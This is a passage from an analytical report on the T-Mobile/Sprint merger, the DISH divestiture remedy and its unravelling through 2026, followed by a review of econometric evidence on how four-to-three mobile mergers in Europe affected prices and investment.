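Merging would also let the two carriers use their combined spectrum at the same sites. In a hypothetical example, one carrier has 100 MHz at 60,000 sites and the other has 200 MHz at 40,000. Multiplying megahertz by sites gives 6 million units of capacity for the first and 8 million for the second, or 14 million in all. If the merged firm keeps 80,000 sites and uses all 300 MHz at each, it has 24 million units, 71 percent more capacity from 20,000 fewer sites. The Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2019) accepted the principle and predicted that the merged network would have more capacity than the two separate networks combined.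 The firm would still have to pay for new equipment at most of its sites, and customers would benefit fully only if competition gave it a reason to cut prices to fill the extra capacity.

The firms also argued that Sprint was too weak to remain a serious competitor. Sprint had over 54 million subscribers and annual revenue of $32.6 billion, so it was not about to close. But it had lost money in almost every year since 2007, had heavy debts, and ran a worse network than its rivals. T-Mobile had made a similar claim about itself in 2011, when AT&T wanted to buy it, and had then recovered. Sprint's decline, however, had lasted much longer and had continued under two owners.

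To persuade the FCC to approve the merger, the firms promised not to raise prices for three years and to cover 97 percent of Americans with 5G in that time. It did so in November 2019 by three votes to two.

### The Justice Department's complaint

On 26 July 2019 the Justice Department both sued to stop the merger and filed a settlement that would allow it. In the complaint, which appears in its *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2019), the department predicted that if the firms merged without a remedy, customers would together pay billions of dollars more each year and the three remaining carriers would find it easier to coordinate their prices.

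The strongest evidence concerned prepaid service, which about 30 percent of retail customers used. Sprint's Boost brand and T-Mobile's Metro brand had been undercutting each other for years. In February 2017 Boost offered four lines for $100 a month, and Metro answered with a promotion that a Sprint executive compared to a left hook. That autumn, when Metro offered three lines for $90, Boost drew up a "Combat Metro" plan and offered five lines for $100. In 2018 Metro cut its entry-level price to $40 and then to $30. Customers of the larger carriers also gained, since Verizon and AT&T introduced unlimited data plans in 2017 only after T-Mobile and Sprint had done so.

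The department put the merged firm's share at about a third of the national market, roughly the same as Verizon's and AT&T's. If we divide that third in proportion to subscribers, 80 million for T-Mobile and 54 million for Sprint, T-Mobile had about 20 percent of the market and Sprint about 13 percent. The merger would then raise the HHI by about 535 points, well over the 200-point increase at which the authorities presumed harm.

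The department also doubted that the promised savings would be large enough to protect customers, particularly in the short term, or that any other firm would enter soon enough to replace Sprint. Its support for the merger therefore depended heavily on DISH.

### The states' lawsuit and Judge Marrero's ruling

A group of states led by New York and California had sued to block the merger in June 2019, and they continued their suit after the federal settlement. They estimated that the merger would cost the two firms' customers at least $4.5 billion a year. At the trial that December, they produced a text message in which Sprint's marketing chief suggested that a merger could raise the company's monthly revenue by $5 per customer. They also argued that DISH would depend on T-Mobile's network for years and had never shown that it could run one.

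Judge Victor Marrero ruled for the merging firms on 11 February 2020. He accepted that their market shares created a presumption of harm, but found that the firms had rebutted it. He expected the merged network to be faster and cheaper to run, and he thought T-Mobile would keep using those advantages to take customers from Verizon and AT&T. He also found that Sprint was unlikely to remain a strong national competitor, although he did not treat it as a failing firm.

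Marrero's other reason was DISH, which already owned a lot of spectrum, would lose money and perhaps licences if it failed to build a network, and had wholesale terms that would let it charge low prices from the start. He also gave some weight to the federal agencies' confidence in the remedy.

The two sides' economists made opposite forecasts, and Marrero thought they largely cancelled each other out. He relied more on the executives' testimony and on T-Mobile's record of disrupting the market. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because T-Mobile built it as a small carrier, and the merger would make the company about as large as its two rivals.

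The settlement also needed approval from a federal court in Washington. By law, the judge in such a review must respect the government's predictions and consider only whether the remedy is reasonable. The Department of Justice's *Court Enters Final Judgment in T-Mobile/Sprint Transaction* reports that the court found the settlement in the public interest. The merger closed on 1 April 2020. Neither court had to decide whether DISH was the best available replacement for Sprint, or whether blocking the merger would have been safer.

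### What the remedy contained

The prices below come from *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier* (Brome, 2019), and most of the other terms come from the proposed judgment.

| Part of the remedy | Terms | Deadline or length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint's prepaid business | DISH buys Boost Mobile, Virgin Mobile and Sprint's own prepaid brand, with 9.3 million customers, for $1.4 billion | Soon after the merger | None specific to DISH |
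| 800 MHz licences | DISH may buy 14 MHz nationwide for $3.6 billion | Three years after the prepaid sale | $360 million if DISH declines, unless its own 5G network serves 20% of the population |
| Wholesale access | DISH's customers use T-Mobile's network | Seven years | Court enforcement |
| Masts and shops | DISH gets first refusal on at least 20,000 cell sites and hundreds of shops that T-Mobile gives up | Five years | T-Mobile pays $50,000 or more per site for many late or unannounced closures |
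| DISH's own network | 5G covering 70% of the population | June 2023 | Up to $2.2 billion |

DISH also got more than 400 of Sprint's employees, and T-Mobile had to provide billing and customer support at cost for up to two years. In return, DISH agreed to lease some of its 600 MHz spectrum to T-Mobile, according to the National Law Review.

The wholesale agreement let DISH sell national service immediately. It could run its own core network, the central equipment that manages calls, data and accounts, while its customers' phones connected through T-Mobile's masts. As DISH built masts in each area, it could move its customers' traffic onto them and stop paying T-Mobile for it. The department called the terms extremely favourable.

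Like roaming, cheap wholesale access weakens a newcomer's reason to build its own network. Suppose a national network costs $3 billion a year to own and run, and wholesale access costs $12 per customer a month. A reseller with 9 million customers pays about $1.3 billion a year for access, and it would need about 21 million customers before its own network became cheaper. If the wholesale price fell to $8, it would need about 31 million. The department relied on the construction deadline and the penalty for missing it to make DISH build before it had enough customers to justify the cost.

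The 800 MHz terms gave DISH more freedom. The penalty for declining to buy the licences was only a tenth of the purchase price, and DISH could avoid it by covering a fifth of the population in time. If DISH declined, T-Mobile had to auction the licences, but it could refuse bids below $3.6 billion. It could not sell to another national carrier without the department's consent.

### DISH compared with Sprint

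DISH began with about a sixth as many customers as Sprint and no mobile network.

| | Sprint before the merger | DISH at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Over 54 million | 9.3 million |
| Type of service | Contract, prepaid and wholesale | Prepaid |
| Network | National | None; access to T-Mobile's |
| Spectrum | 800 MHz, a large 2.5 GHz holding and other bands | Unused low- and mid-band licences; option on Sprint's 800 MHz |
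| Experience as a carrier | Decades | None |

Transferring the prepaid customers also did little to reduce concentration. By the same rough market shares, the transfer gave DISH a little over 2 percent of the market and cut the merger's increase in the HHI from about 535 points to about 390.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, doubted at the time that a fourth carrier assembled by the government would make up for the loss of Sprint. Several economists, including Nicholas Economides and John Kwoka, warned that DISH would begin as a reseller dependent on one of its main competitors and might never match Sprint. Other critics pointed out that DISH had spent years collecting mobile licences without building a network, and expected it to build only enough to keep the licences.

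The Department of Justice received 32 comments on the settlement, most of them in favour of the merger or the remedy. It replied that DISH already had much of the spectrum it needed, that an existing business would give it more reason to invest, and that it risked substantial penalties if it failed to build a network. The department was right that the penalties would make DISH build one, but this was not enough to replace Sprint, as critics had warned.

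### A network with few customers

DISH took over Boost in July 2020 and lost customers almost from the beginning. It had about 7 million by the end of 2024, even though it had bought several small resellers. The number rose to 7.5 million by the end of 2025, still about a fifth below the 9.3 million in the original deal.

Some of DISH's trouble came from depending on T-Mobile. Many Boost customers had older phones that worked only on Sprint's 3G network, which T-Mobile closed in March 2022. DISH complained that the shutdown came sooner than it had expected and that replacing the phones would be expensive. Before the shutdown, DISH had also signed a ten-year agreement to use AT&T's network, worth at least $5 billion to AT&T. A second supplier improved DISH's bargaining position, but it still had to pay a rival to serve nearly every customer.

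DISH opened its own network in Las Vegas in May 2022. It reported covering 20 percent of the population that June and more than 70 percent a year later, in time to avoid the penalties. It had more than 15,000 sites by then and about 24,000 by the end of 2024. Building the network so quickly was a considerable engineering achievement, particularly since its new design ran much of the network as software on ordinary computers.

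The coverage target counted the people who lived within reach of EchoStar's network, but few of them used it. In May 2025, fewer than a fifth of EchoStar's customers were on its own network. At first, most popular phones did not support the network's combination of frequencies, and existing customers had little reason to replace a phone that worked. EchoStar was therefore paying for a large network while also paying AT&T or T-Mobile to carry most of its customers.

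### DISH lets the 800 MHz option lapse

DISH had three years, until mid-2023, to buy Sprint's 800 MHz licences for $3.6 billion. By then it was spending heavily on construction and could borrow only at high rates. In November 2022 it had borrowed $2 billion at 11.75 percent. At that rate, financing the purchase would have cost about $420 million a year in interest, or $57 per customer.

DISH asked the court for more time to buy the licences from T-Mobile. The Justice Department responded in *United States’ Response to Defendant DISH Network Corp.’s Motion for Relief* (2023), and that October it joined DISH and T-Mobile in a *Consent Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2023). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the change in its *Order Granting Consent to Modify Final Judgment* (2023). DISH paid T-Mobile $100 million for an extension to 1 April 2024, but it could not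 finance the purchase and let the option lapse. T-Mobile then offered the licences at auction, and no bidder met the minimum price.

The result would have been the same if the department had insisted on the original deadline. DISH did not owe the $360 million penalty because it had met the 20 percent coverage condition. A remedy that depends on a later purchase works only if the buyer can pay when the money is due.

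### Missed interest payments and the spectrum sales

EchoStar, which DISH founder Charlie Ergen also controlled, took over DISH at the end of 2023. The combined company owed well over $20 billion. DISH had paid for much of its spectrum with money from satellite television, but its television customers were leaving for streaming services. In November 2024 EchoStar's plan to sell the television business to its rival DirecTV fell through because DISH's bondholders refused to accept a loss.

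In September 2024 the FCC extended some of EchoStar's later construction deadlines in return for faster building elsewhere. On 9 May 2025 the agency's new chairman, Brendan Carr, opened an inquiry into whether EchoStar was meeting its obligations and properly using its 2 GHz satellite spectrum. SpaceX had been telling the FCC that EchoStar barely used that band.

EchoStar stopped spending on its network and did not pay about $326 million of interest due on 30 May, blaming the uncertainty over its licences. It made the payment before the grace period ended. A lender could reasonably have worried about the inquiry, because the licences were EchoStar's most valuable assets and the FCC could take some of them back.

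In August 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell its 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz licences to AT&T for about $23 billion. In September it agreed to sell most of its remaining mid-band spectrum to SpaceX for $17 billion, half in SpaceX shares. The SpaceX deal covered the AWS-4 and H-block licences (Communications Daily, *Petitions to Deny SpaceX's EchoStar Spectrum Deal Due Oct. 30*, 2025), which SpaceX wanted for connecting its Starlink satellites directly to phones (SatNews, *Public Comment Window Closes for SpaceX and EchoStar’s $17 Billion Spectrum Transfer*, 2025). The FCC then closed its inquiry.

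The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026, and Boost became mainly a reseller again.

### The court releases DISH

A court order still required EchoStar to run its own network, but the company had hardly any spectrum to run it on. A week after the FCC's approvals, the Justice Department filed an unopposed motion to end that requirement, according to its case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Deutsche Telekom AG, et al*. Fierce Network's *EchoStar off hook for operating own mobile network* reports that nobody commented during the month allowed. Judge Timothy Kelly granted the motion on 14 July 2026.

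By then the order could not have achieved much. Refusing the motion would not have returned the licences, and the department had little reason to punish a firm for abandoning a network after the FCC had approved the sale of its spectrum. If the two agencies wanted to insist on a fourth carrier, they needed to do so when they reviewed the sales.

EchoStar is still fighting tower companies to which it owes billions of dollars after the end of its network (Wireless Estimator's *Judge ends EchoStar's obligation to build its own mobile network*). It has argued that the FCC's pressure forced it to sell and excuses it from its tower leases. DISH's television businesses entered bankruptcy in the summer of 2026 with $14 billion of debt (Law360's *DISH Hits Ch. 11 With $14B In Debt After AT&T Deal Is Delayed*) and left it in late September. The wireless business was still in bankruptcy in October,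 when Neenan's *Dish Wireless Bankruptcy Pause to Continue* (2026) reported that a pause in the litigation would continue.

### Why DISH did not replace Sprint

EchoStar blames the FCC. The FCC's inquiry certainly made it harder for the company to borrow and probably determined when it sold. But EchoStar had been losing customers for nearly five years before the inquiry began, it had already given up the 800 MHz licences, and most of its customers were not using its network. It also has a financial reason to blame the FCC, since doing so may reduce what it owes for its towers.

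DISH's debt explains more of its difficulties as a carrier. A new network loses money for years, so its owner needs either patient investors or a profitable business elsewhere. Free Mobile and Iliad's Italian carrier could rely on a growing French broadband company, while DISH relied on a shrinking satellite television business and had already borrowed heavily to buy spectrum. It spent another $7.3 billion on 3.45 GHz licences in the auction that ended in January 2022. The Justice Department could see most of these weaknesses in 2019, although it could not have foreseen how sharply interest rates would rise.

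The late start did less damage. DISH might have kept more customers if its network had been ready in 2021, but it would also have started paying for the network a year earlier. Either way, it had too few customers to cover the cost, largely because of the remedy's design. The remedy gave DISH 9.3 million prepaid customers, who bring in less money than contract customers and switch carriers more easily. DISH had to build a contract business from almost nothing against three carriers with better coverage.

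The rising value of spectrum also gave EchoStar a reason to leave. In August and September 2025, it agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for a total of $40 billion. If it could earn 7 percent a year on that money, keeping the spectrum meant forgoing $2.8 billion a year, or about $31 a month for each of its 7.5 million customers. That is not far below what a prepaid customer typically pays. With 40 million customers, the figure would have been about $6 each. A small firm that gets valuable assets from a regulator may therefore do better by selling them than by using them, unless the regulator blocks the sale.

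The American market may support only three national carriers. Sprint struggled for years as the fourth, and DISH failed to replace it. But Sprint had suffered from a badly managed merger with Nextel and expensive mistakes over network technology, while DISH never had enough customers to show whether an efficient fourth carrier could survive. The two failures suggest that a fourth carrier would be difficult and expensive, but they do not prove that it is impossible. SpaceX is now spending billions of dollars on the possibility of a fourth carrier.

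### SpaceX buys the licences once meant for DISH

On 8 October 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy 800 MHz licences from Grain Management, an American investment firm. The Justice Department had meant these licences for DISH. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) traces their history.

T-Mobile acquired the 800 MHz licences with Sprint, which had acquired them with Nextel. After DISH's option to buy them lapsed in April 2024 and the auction failed, T-Mobile agreed in March 2025 to sell them to Grain for $2.9 billion in cash plus some 600 MHz licences. The FCC approved the deal on 1 July 2026, and Grain announced in August that it had completed the purchase (RF Globalnet's *Grain Management Completes Acquisition Of Nationwide 800 MHz Spectrum Portfolio*). SpaceX is buying the spectrum that Grain bought from T-Mobile (Telecompaper's *SpaceX buys more mobile spectrum in 800MHz band*).

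*Earthquake in the Sky* (Hearn, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that SpaceX is paying about $8 billion in cash for the licences. DISH could have bought them for $3.6 billion, but in 2024 it could not have known that they would later sell for more than twice that, and nobody else would pay $3.6 billion then either. The licences became more useful afterwards because satellites that connect directly to phones improved and the FCC relaxed some old restrictions on the band.

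The FCC also tried to stop Grain from leaving the spectrum idle. Grain had proposed construction deadlines of six and twelve years, later shortened to three and nine. The FCC set them at three and eight, applied them to each licence separately, and banned networks built only to keep a licence. It offered clearly defined targets for satellite service if Grain chose a satellite company through a competitive process and filed a complete application before the end of 2026.

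The FCC accepted SpaceX's application for review on 11 November 2026, but this was not an approval. The deal covers 546 licences reaching nearly the whole population (Baldock, 2026, *FCC accepts SpaceX application to acquire 800MHz spectrum*). The agency set deadlines of 1 December for objections and 8 December for responses. According to Neenan (2026), in *AT&T to FCC*, AT&T asked the agency to examine the deal closely, while Ukrainian groups and the organisation Frequency Forward wanted it blocked because SpaceX had restricted its service in Ukraine. AT&T's request may raise valid points, but the company would also lose customers to a new national carrier.

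### Could SpaceX become the fourth carrier?

SpaceX says that the purchase will help Starlink become "a major mobile carrier in the U.S." Investors took this seriously, and shares in AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon each fell about 6 percent in after-hours trading. Neenan (2026) reported in *SpaceX Acquiring Grain Spectrum to Support Mobile Ambitions* that analysts were more sceptical.

The main reason for doubt is capacity. A satellite can reach places without masts, but each beam covers a large area, and everyone in it shares the same frequencies. A beam 20 kilometres across, for example, covers about 314 square kilometres. A ground network with one mast per square kilometre could reuse the same frequencies about 314 times in that area. Satellites are therefore well suited to remote places, but SpaceX would need ground sites to serve a city. Low-band spectrum helps signals get indoors but doesn't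 change this calculation much.

SpaceX appears to accept the point. According to Oberoi (2026), in *SpaceX eyes US carrier acquisition for its growing cellular ambitions*, Qualcomm has agreed to supply it with equipment for a national 5G network, and SpaceX reportedly wants access to about 80,000 cell sites. That is more than three times as many as DISH had at the end of 2024. SpaceX's spectrum would still be limited, at about 79 MHz compared with up to 405 MHz for AT&T after AT&T's own purchase from EchoStar. The 79 MHz consists of 50 MHz from the AWS-4 and H-block licences, up to 14 MHz from the Grain purchase, and 15 MHz of AWS-3 spectrum that SpaceX agreed to buy from EchoStar in November 2025 for about $2.6 billion in shares.

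SpaceX would also need customers, and it could get them through Boost. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that SpaceX had discussed buying Boost or partnering with it, and that Elon Musk had spoken directly to Ergen (Neenan 2026, *SpaceX Reportedly in Talks to Buy or Partner with EchoStar’s Boost Mobile*). The talks were preliminary, according to *SpaceX looking into buying Boost Mobile or use network* (Miller 2026).

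Buying Boost would give SpaceX several million customers but might not give it a network to serve them. Boost depends on wholesale agreements with AT&T and T-Mobile, and analysts doubt that SpaceX would inherit them (de Looper, 2026, *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*). Without those agreements, SpaceX would have to negotiate with two companies it hopes to take customers from, much as DISH did, but without a court order requiring T-Mobile to cooperate.

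SpaceX has advantages that DISH lacked, including satellites that connect directly to phones and the ability to pay $8 billion in cash for spectrum. It also has more freedom to change its plans, because it can meet the conditions on the 800 MHz licences with either a ground network covering enough people by 2029 and 2034 or a satellite service that reaches set quality levels by 2029, 2031 and 2036. It could therefore keep the licences without ever building a ground network that competes with the three national carriers.

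Musk has also raised the possibility of buying an established carrier, and says SpaceX could use its spectrum ten times more efficiently. If SpaceX bought AT&T, T-Mobile or Verizon, it would become a national carrier immediately, but the country would still have only three.

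## Measuring what mergers did to prices and investment

Economists still disagree about whether Americans pay more for mobile service because T-Mobile bought Sprint. Measuring the merger's effect means comparing what carriers charged after 2020 with what they would have charged if Sprint had stayed independent, which nobody can observe. Studies of past mergers have to estimate such hypothetical prices, and the estimates vary a great deal. For the 2013 merger that left Austria with three carriers, the Austrian regulator's own results range from a 7 percent fall in prices to a 90 percent rise, depending on the method, the period and the type of customer.

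### Choosing what to measure

The easiest price measure to find is average revenue per user, a carrier's revenue divided by its number of customers, because carriers publish it. But it depends on how much service customers buy as well as on prices. If customers move to larger plans, revenue per user rises even if plan prices stay the same. It may also include the fees that other carriers pay to connect calls to those customers.

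A tariff basket holds usage constant. An economist chooses a monthly usage level, such as 100 minutes of calls and 2 GB of data, then finds the cheapest plan that covers it in each country and quarter. The result is closer to a true price, though many people never switch to the cheapest plan. Baskets also go out of date quickly and usually leave out discounts on phones.

Revenue per gigabyte reflects larger data allowances, which a fixed basket misses. But it falls whenever people use more data, whatever the reason. If a customer goes from paying €20 for 2 GB to paying €22 for 4 GB, the bill rises 10 percent and the price per gigabyte falls 45 percent. Whether the customer is better off depends on how much they value the extra data.

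Most studies measure investment by capital expenditure, the money carriers spend on masts, equipment and other lasting assets. This spending comes in bursts when a new generation of technology arrives, and some of it may be wasted. Speed and coverage are closer to what customers notice, but coverage no longer varies much among rich countries. According to BEREC's *Europe's Telecom Reality Check* (2026), 5G reached 94.3 percent of EU households in 2024, about the same share as in the United States, Canada and China.

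### Comparing with countries that had no merger

Mobile prices were falling nearly everywhere in the years that most studies cover, so a before-and-after comparison would make almost any merger appear to lower prices. Comparing price levels between countries with three and four carriers is also unreliable, because those countries differ in income, geography and much else. Difference-in-differences avoids both problems by comparing the change in prices where a merger happened with the change where none did.

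| | Monthly bill before | Monthly bill after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a merger | €20 | €18 | −10% |
| Country without one | €25 | €20 | −20% |

If the bill in the merger country had also fallen by 20 percent, it would have reached €16. The actual bill is €18, so the estimated effect of the merger is a rise of €2, or 12.5 percent, even though customers pay less than they used to.

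The method assumes that prices in both countries would have followed the same path without the merger. If the economist expects equal falls in euros instead of percentages, the merger country's bill should have dropped by €5, to €15, and the estimated effect becomes 20 percent. This choice matters most for a country where prices were low to begin with. The estimate also depends on earlier trends. If the merger country's bill had already been falling by 10 percent per period and the other country's by 20 percent, an economist who assumes those trends would have continued would find no effect.

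A synthetic control replaces the comparison country with a weighted average of several countries. A computer picks the weights so that the average matches the merger country as closely as possible before the merger, and any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Schwarz (2017), an economist at the Austrian regulator, gives the weights behind one such study in *BEREC Merger Report*. For light users, synthetic Austria was 52 percent Sweden, 30 percent Portugal and 18 percent Belgium. For medium users, it was mostly Denmark and Spain, with only 2 percent from Sweden. A price war in Sweden could therefore distort the result for light users but would barely affect the result for medium users.

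To check whether a gap could be due to chance, economists repeat the exercise for each comparison country as if the merger had happened there. Suppose Austria shows the largest gap of eleven countries. If the merger had no effect, Austria would still rank first by chance about one time in eleven, or 9 percent of the time. With only eleven countries, the test cannot give stronger evidence than that.

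### Two early mergers, one with a remedy

Most four-to-three mergers came with conditions, so a study usually measures the merger and the remedy together. Aguzzoni, Buehler and colleagues (2015) ran into this problem in Austria in *Ex-post analysis of two mobile telecom mergers*. Their employers, the European Commission and the Dutch and Austrian regulators, carried out the study jointly. The Commission had approved both mergers.

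In 2006 T-Mobile, with 24 percent of Austrian customers, bought tele.ring, which had 12 percent, reducing the number of carriers from five to four. The Commission thought tele.ring was the most aggressive competitor in the country, so it made T-Mobile transfer some of tele.ring's spectrum and masts to the two smallest remaining carriers, Orange and Hutchison. Aguzzoni and colleagues compared Austrian tariff baskets with those in countries that had no merger, using difference-in-differences and synthetic controls. Their more credible estimates range from a 2 percent to a 20 percent fall in prices. They ruled out a significant rise but were not confident that the merger had lowered prices. They also could not tell whether it would have been harmless without the remedy.

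In 2007 T-Mobile, with 14 percent of Dutch customers, bought Orange, with 12 percent, leaving three carriers. The merger had no remedy that could also have affected prices. Dutch prices did not rise in absolute terms, but Aguzzoni and colleagues estimated that they ended up higher than they would otherwise have been, by 10 to 15 percent for heavier users. Some of that difference may have been a delayed effect of a 2005 merger, in which the largest carrier, KPN, bought the fifth-largest, Telfort.

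Economists who study the 2024 merger of Orange and MásMóvil in Spain will face the same problem as in Austria, because the decision that approved the merger also gave Digi its spectrum. Authorities block or discourage the mergers they think most harmful, so the evidence comes only from those they let through, and no statistical method removes this limit.

### Bills and concentration in 33 countries

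A panel study follows many countries over many years, so its result does not depend on a single merger. The largest, *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2017), covers 33 rich countries, not including the United States, from 2002 to 2014, though its main results start in 2006. It measures prices by the cheapest tariffs for low, medium and high users at each country's two largest carriers, and investment by carriers' quarterly capital spending. It compares each country's changes with changes elsewhere at the same time, so lasting differences between countries, such as geography, do not affect the comparison.

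Genakos and colleagues also had to account for the fact that prices can affect concentration. A small carrier that cuts its prices wins customers, which changes the HHI. They needed something that shifted market shares without directly affecting the large carriers' tariffs, so they turned to the fees that carriers charge each other for connecting calls. Many regulators let small carriers charge higher fees than large ones, which helped the small ones grow. The study used the gap between the highest and lowest fees, together with the number of carriers, to isolate changes in concentration that prices had not caused.

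"Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications" found that bills rose by about 20 percent for every 1,000-point increase in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. Its best-known estimate is that a merger reducing four equal carriers to three equal carriers, which adds roughly 800 points, raises bills by 16.3 percent compared with no merger (90 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 24.7 percent). Bills were falling by about 2.2 percent a quarter over the period, so the increase would offset nearly two years of that decline.

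The estimated rise in bills depends on the assumed market shares, the period and the countries included. Going from four equal carriers to three equal ones assumes that the merged firm loses a third of its combined customers. If it kept them all, the HHI would rise by 1,250 points and bills by 25.5 percent. For the 800-point merger, the same arithmetic implies a rise in bills of about 7 percent using the estimate for 2006–09 and about 38 percent using the one for 2010–14, though the later estimate is very imprecise. With European countries only, the rise is about 8 percent.

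The data cover only the two largest carriers in each country, which are rarely the ones merging. Merging firms usually have the strongest reason to raise prices, so the true effect may be larger. The data also include no figures on resellers.

The work by Genakos and colleagues began as a report for CERRE (2015), a research centre in Brussels, and some of the centre's members paid for it. By the time of the 2017 version, Valletti was the Commission's chief competition economist. The researchers found that investment per carrier rose along with prices, so the results don't fully support either side.

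### Austria, Ireland and Germany

There are more studies of the Austrian merger of Hutchison and Orange than of any other mobile merger in Europe. The Austrian regulator, RTR, published its *Ex-post analysis of the merger between H3G Austria and Orange Austria* in 2016. The analysis compared Austrian tariffs for new customers with those in countries that had no merger, and reported separate results for smartphone users and for "traditional" users, who needed little data.

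| Period and method | Smartphone users | Traditional users |
|---|---|---|
| First year, common trend | −1.7% (not significant) | −6.9% (not significant) |
| First year, separate trends | +24.2% | −5.7% (not significant) |
| Second year, common trend | +30.1% | +27.6% |
| Second year, separate trends | +90.2% | +31.3% |
| Second year, synthetic control | +50.4% | +22.3% |

In every estimate, prices in the second year after the merger were higher than they would have been without it. For smartphone users, the largest estimated increase is three times the smallest. Mobile service in Austria had been unusually cheap before the merger, so prices there had less room to fall than in the comparison countries, which probably inflates some of the estimates.

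Austria's competition authority estimated that prices for existing customers rose 14 to 20 percent between 2012 and 2014. That figure covers two connected deals, because Hutchison sold one of Orange's brands to the market leader at the same time. According to RTR, the competition authority had objected to both deals and the regulator had been very critical of them, so both bodies were testing their own predictions.

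BEREC (2018) extended the work to the Irish and German mergers of 2014. It applied both methods described above to tariffs from 13 countries between 2011 and 2016. In Austria, it found higher prices for low and medium users in 2014 and 2015, but the effect faded in 2016. Schwarz attributes the delay to the remedy, because the carriers took about a year and a half to respond even after the first reseller entered. Schwarz also notes that the mergers in Austria and Germany probably worsened network quality for a while, as the firms struggled to combine their networks.

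The results for Ireland and Germany are weaker, partly because the data end about 18 months after the mergers. Schwarz thinks that, on balance, they point to price rises in both countries, although the synthetic control showed no significant effect in Ireland. GSMA's *BEREC Study Fails to Contribute Robust New Evidence on Mergers* quotes BEREC's conclusion that there is "at least some evidence" of higher prices for new customers, and argues that even this is too strong.

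Regulators paid for these studies, and some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Schwarz, for example, was also an economist on the 2015 study of the earlier Austrian merger. The studies are therefore less independent than a reader would assume from counting them, though this does not make them wrong.

### What happens if data gets more weight

The main challenge to the Austrian findings comes from economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon. In *Do four-to-three mobile mergers harm consumers?*, Padilla, Klein and colleagues (2023) reviewed the studies they could find and concluded that such mergers had little or no lasting effect on prices and often improved quality. Vodafone gave financial support to an earlier paper from the firm, *Mobile market structure* (Padilla, Reynolds and Perkins, 2021), and was seeking approval to merge with Three when the 2023 review appeared.

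Their best argument is that a basket fixed at 2013 levels would describe few customers two years later, because mobile data use in Austria roughly quadrupled between early 2013 and late 2015. Using a synthetic control, BEREC found no effect for its high-use basket, which came closest to what people were using by then.

A merger's measured effect on prices can depend heavily on the weight given to data. Aimene and colleagues, in *Impact of mobile operators consolidation on unitary price* (2019), estimated that the Austrian merger lowered the price of data by 42 percent and raised the price of calls by 49 percent. A customer who had spent half their bill on each would pay about 3 percent more in total, while one who had spent three-quarters on data would pay 19 percent less. Carriers sell calls and data together, though, so estimating separate prices requires an assumption about how much of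 the bundle's price to assign to each.

Padilla and colleagues then tested six mergers using revenue per gigabyte. They asked whether it fell faster or slower after each merger than before.

| Merger | Fall in revenue per gigabyte after the merger |
|---|---|
| Austria, 2013 | Faster |
| Ireland, 2014 | Faster |
| Germany, 2014 | No significant change |
| Italy, 2016 (until Iliad entered) | No significant change |
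| Netherlands, 2018 | Slower |
| United States, 2020 | No significant change |

This test compares each country only with its own past. In Austria and Ireland, 4G spread and data use grew rapidly in the years after the mergers, so revenue per gigabyte might have fallen faster even without them. Padilla and colleagues attribute the slower fall in the Netherlands, an unfavourable result, largely to slower growth in data use after 2019. By the same reasoning, rapid growth in data use may explain the faster falls in Austria and Ireland.

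Italy is a rare case where a merger's effects can be observed before its remedy began, because Iliad entered well over a year after the merger. The review found no apparent rise in Italian prices during that gap. But the other carriers knew Iliad was coming and may have kept prices down to avoid making its entry easier.

The disagreement extends beyond regulators and consultants. Fruits and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, ten of them on particular mergers, and told the OECD that about half of the ten found lower prices in the short term and half found higher ones. Some studies of the same merger reached opposite results. Counting studies does not settle the matter, because studies that give little weight to mobile data measure something different from studies that give it a lot. For Austria, there is good evidence that customers who used little data faced higher prices for about two years,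 but it is much less clear that heavy users did.

### Investment by each carrier and in the whole country

Genakos and colleagues found that the merger that raises bills by 16.3 percent also raises investment per carrier by 19.3 percent. Carriers often cite results like this, but the merger also leaves one fewer carrier investing. Suppose four carriers each invest 100 a year, for a total of 400. If three remain and each invests 119.3, the total falls to 358, a drop of more than 10 percent.

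That calculation uses only the estimate per carrier. When Genakos and colleagues estimated the country's total investment directly, they found a rise of roughly 10 percent for the same merger, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall. Missing data on smaller carriers was part of the problem, and without a correction for it, the estimated rise was about two and a half times as large.

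Their figures also show that the average carrier would invest roughly 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit in its network. The average carrier in the data invested $165 million a quarter and earned $386 million before interest, tax and depreciation. The merger would add about $32 million to that investment and $149 million to that profit. Both would rise partly because each remaining carrier would have more customers.

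Other country-level studies give little support to the claim that mergers raise investment. WIK-Consult's *Competition & Investment*, a report for Ofcom, found no link between higher concentration and more investment. It also cites a 2015 study by Frontier Economics for the GSMA that found no clear effect on investment per subscriber. HSBC, however, found that investment was highest where carriers' profit margins were about 38 percent. In 2020, Ofcom's own economists used synthetic controls and found no effect on total investment in Austria and a fall in Ireland. Padilla and colleagues say the Irish result is no longer significant if the comparison uses five years of pre-merger data.

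| Study | Effect on total investment in the country |
|---|---|
| Genakos and colleagues, 33 countries | Not significant |
| WIK-Consult, several countries | None found |
| Frontier Economics for the GSMA, 2015 | No clear effect per subscriber |
| Ofcom, Austria | None found |
| Ofcom, Ireland | Fall |

Aguzzoni and colleagues studied only prices, and BEREC's 2018 study looked at network quality but not spending. The review by Padilla and colleagues did not produce a new estimate of total investment. *Static or Dynamic Efficiency*, an academic study of five European mergers, covered the capital spending of the merging firms and their rivals. It found that the effects varied a lot between cases, but investment tended to rise after mergers that raised prices and fall after those that lowered them. It may therefore be hard to get better-funded networks without higher prices.

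As Gratz argued, networks can improve even if total investment falls, so a study has to measure speed or reliability directly to find out whether they did. Ofcom measured 4G download speeds and found they were lower than expected for two years after the Austrian merger and from 18 months after the Irish one. In a 2017 study of the Austrian merger, the GSMA found improvements in both speed and coverage. The two studies used different comparison countries, and Padilla and colleagues criticise Ofcom for not accounting for how quickly each country built its 4G network.

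### American prices after T-Mobile bought Sprint

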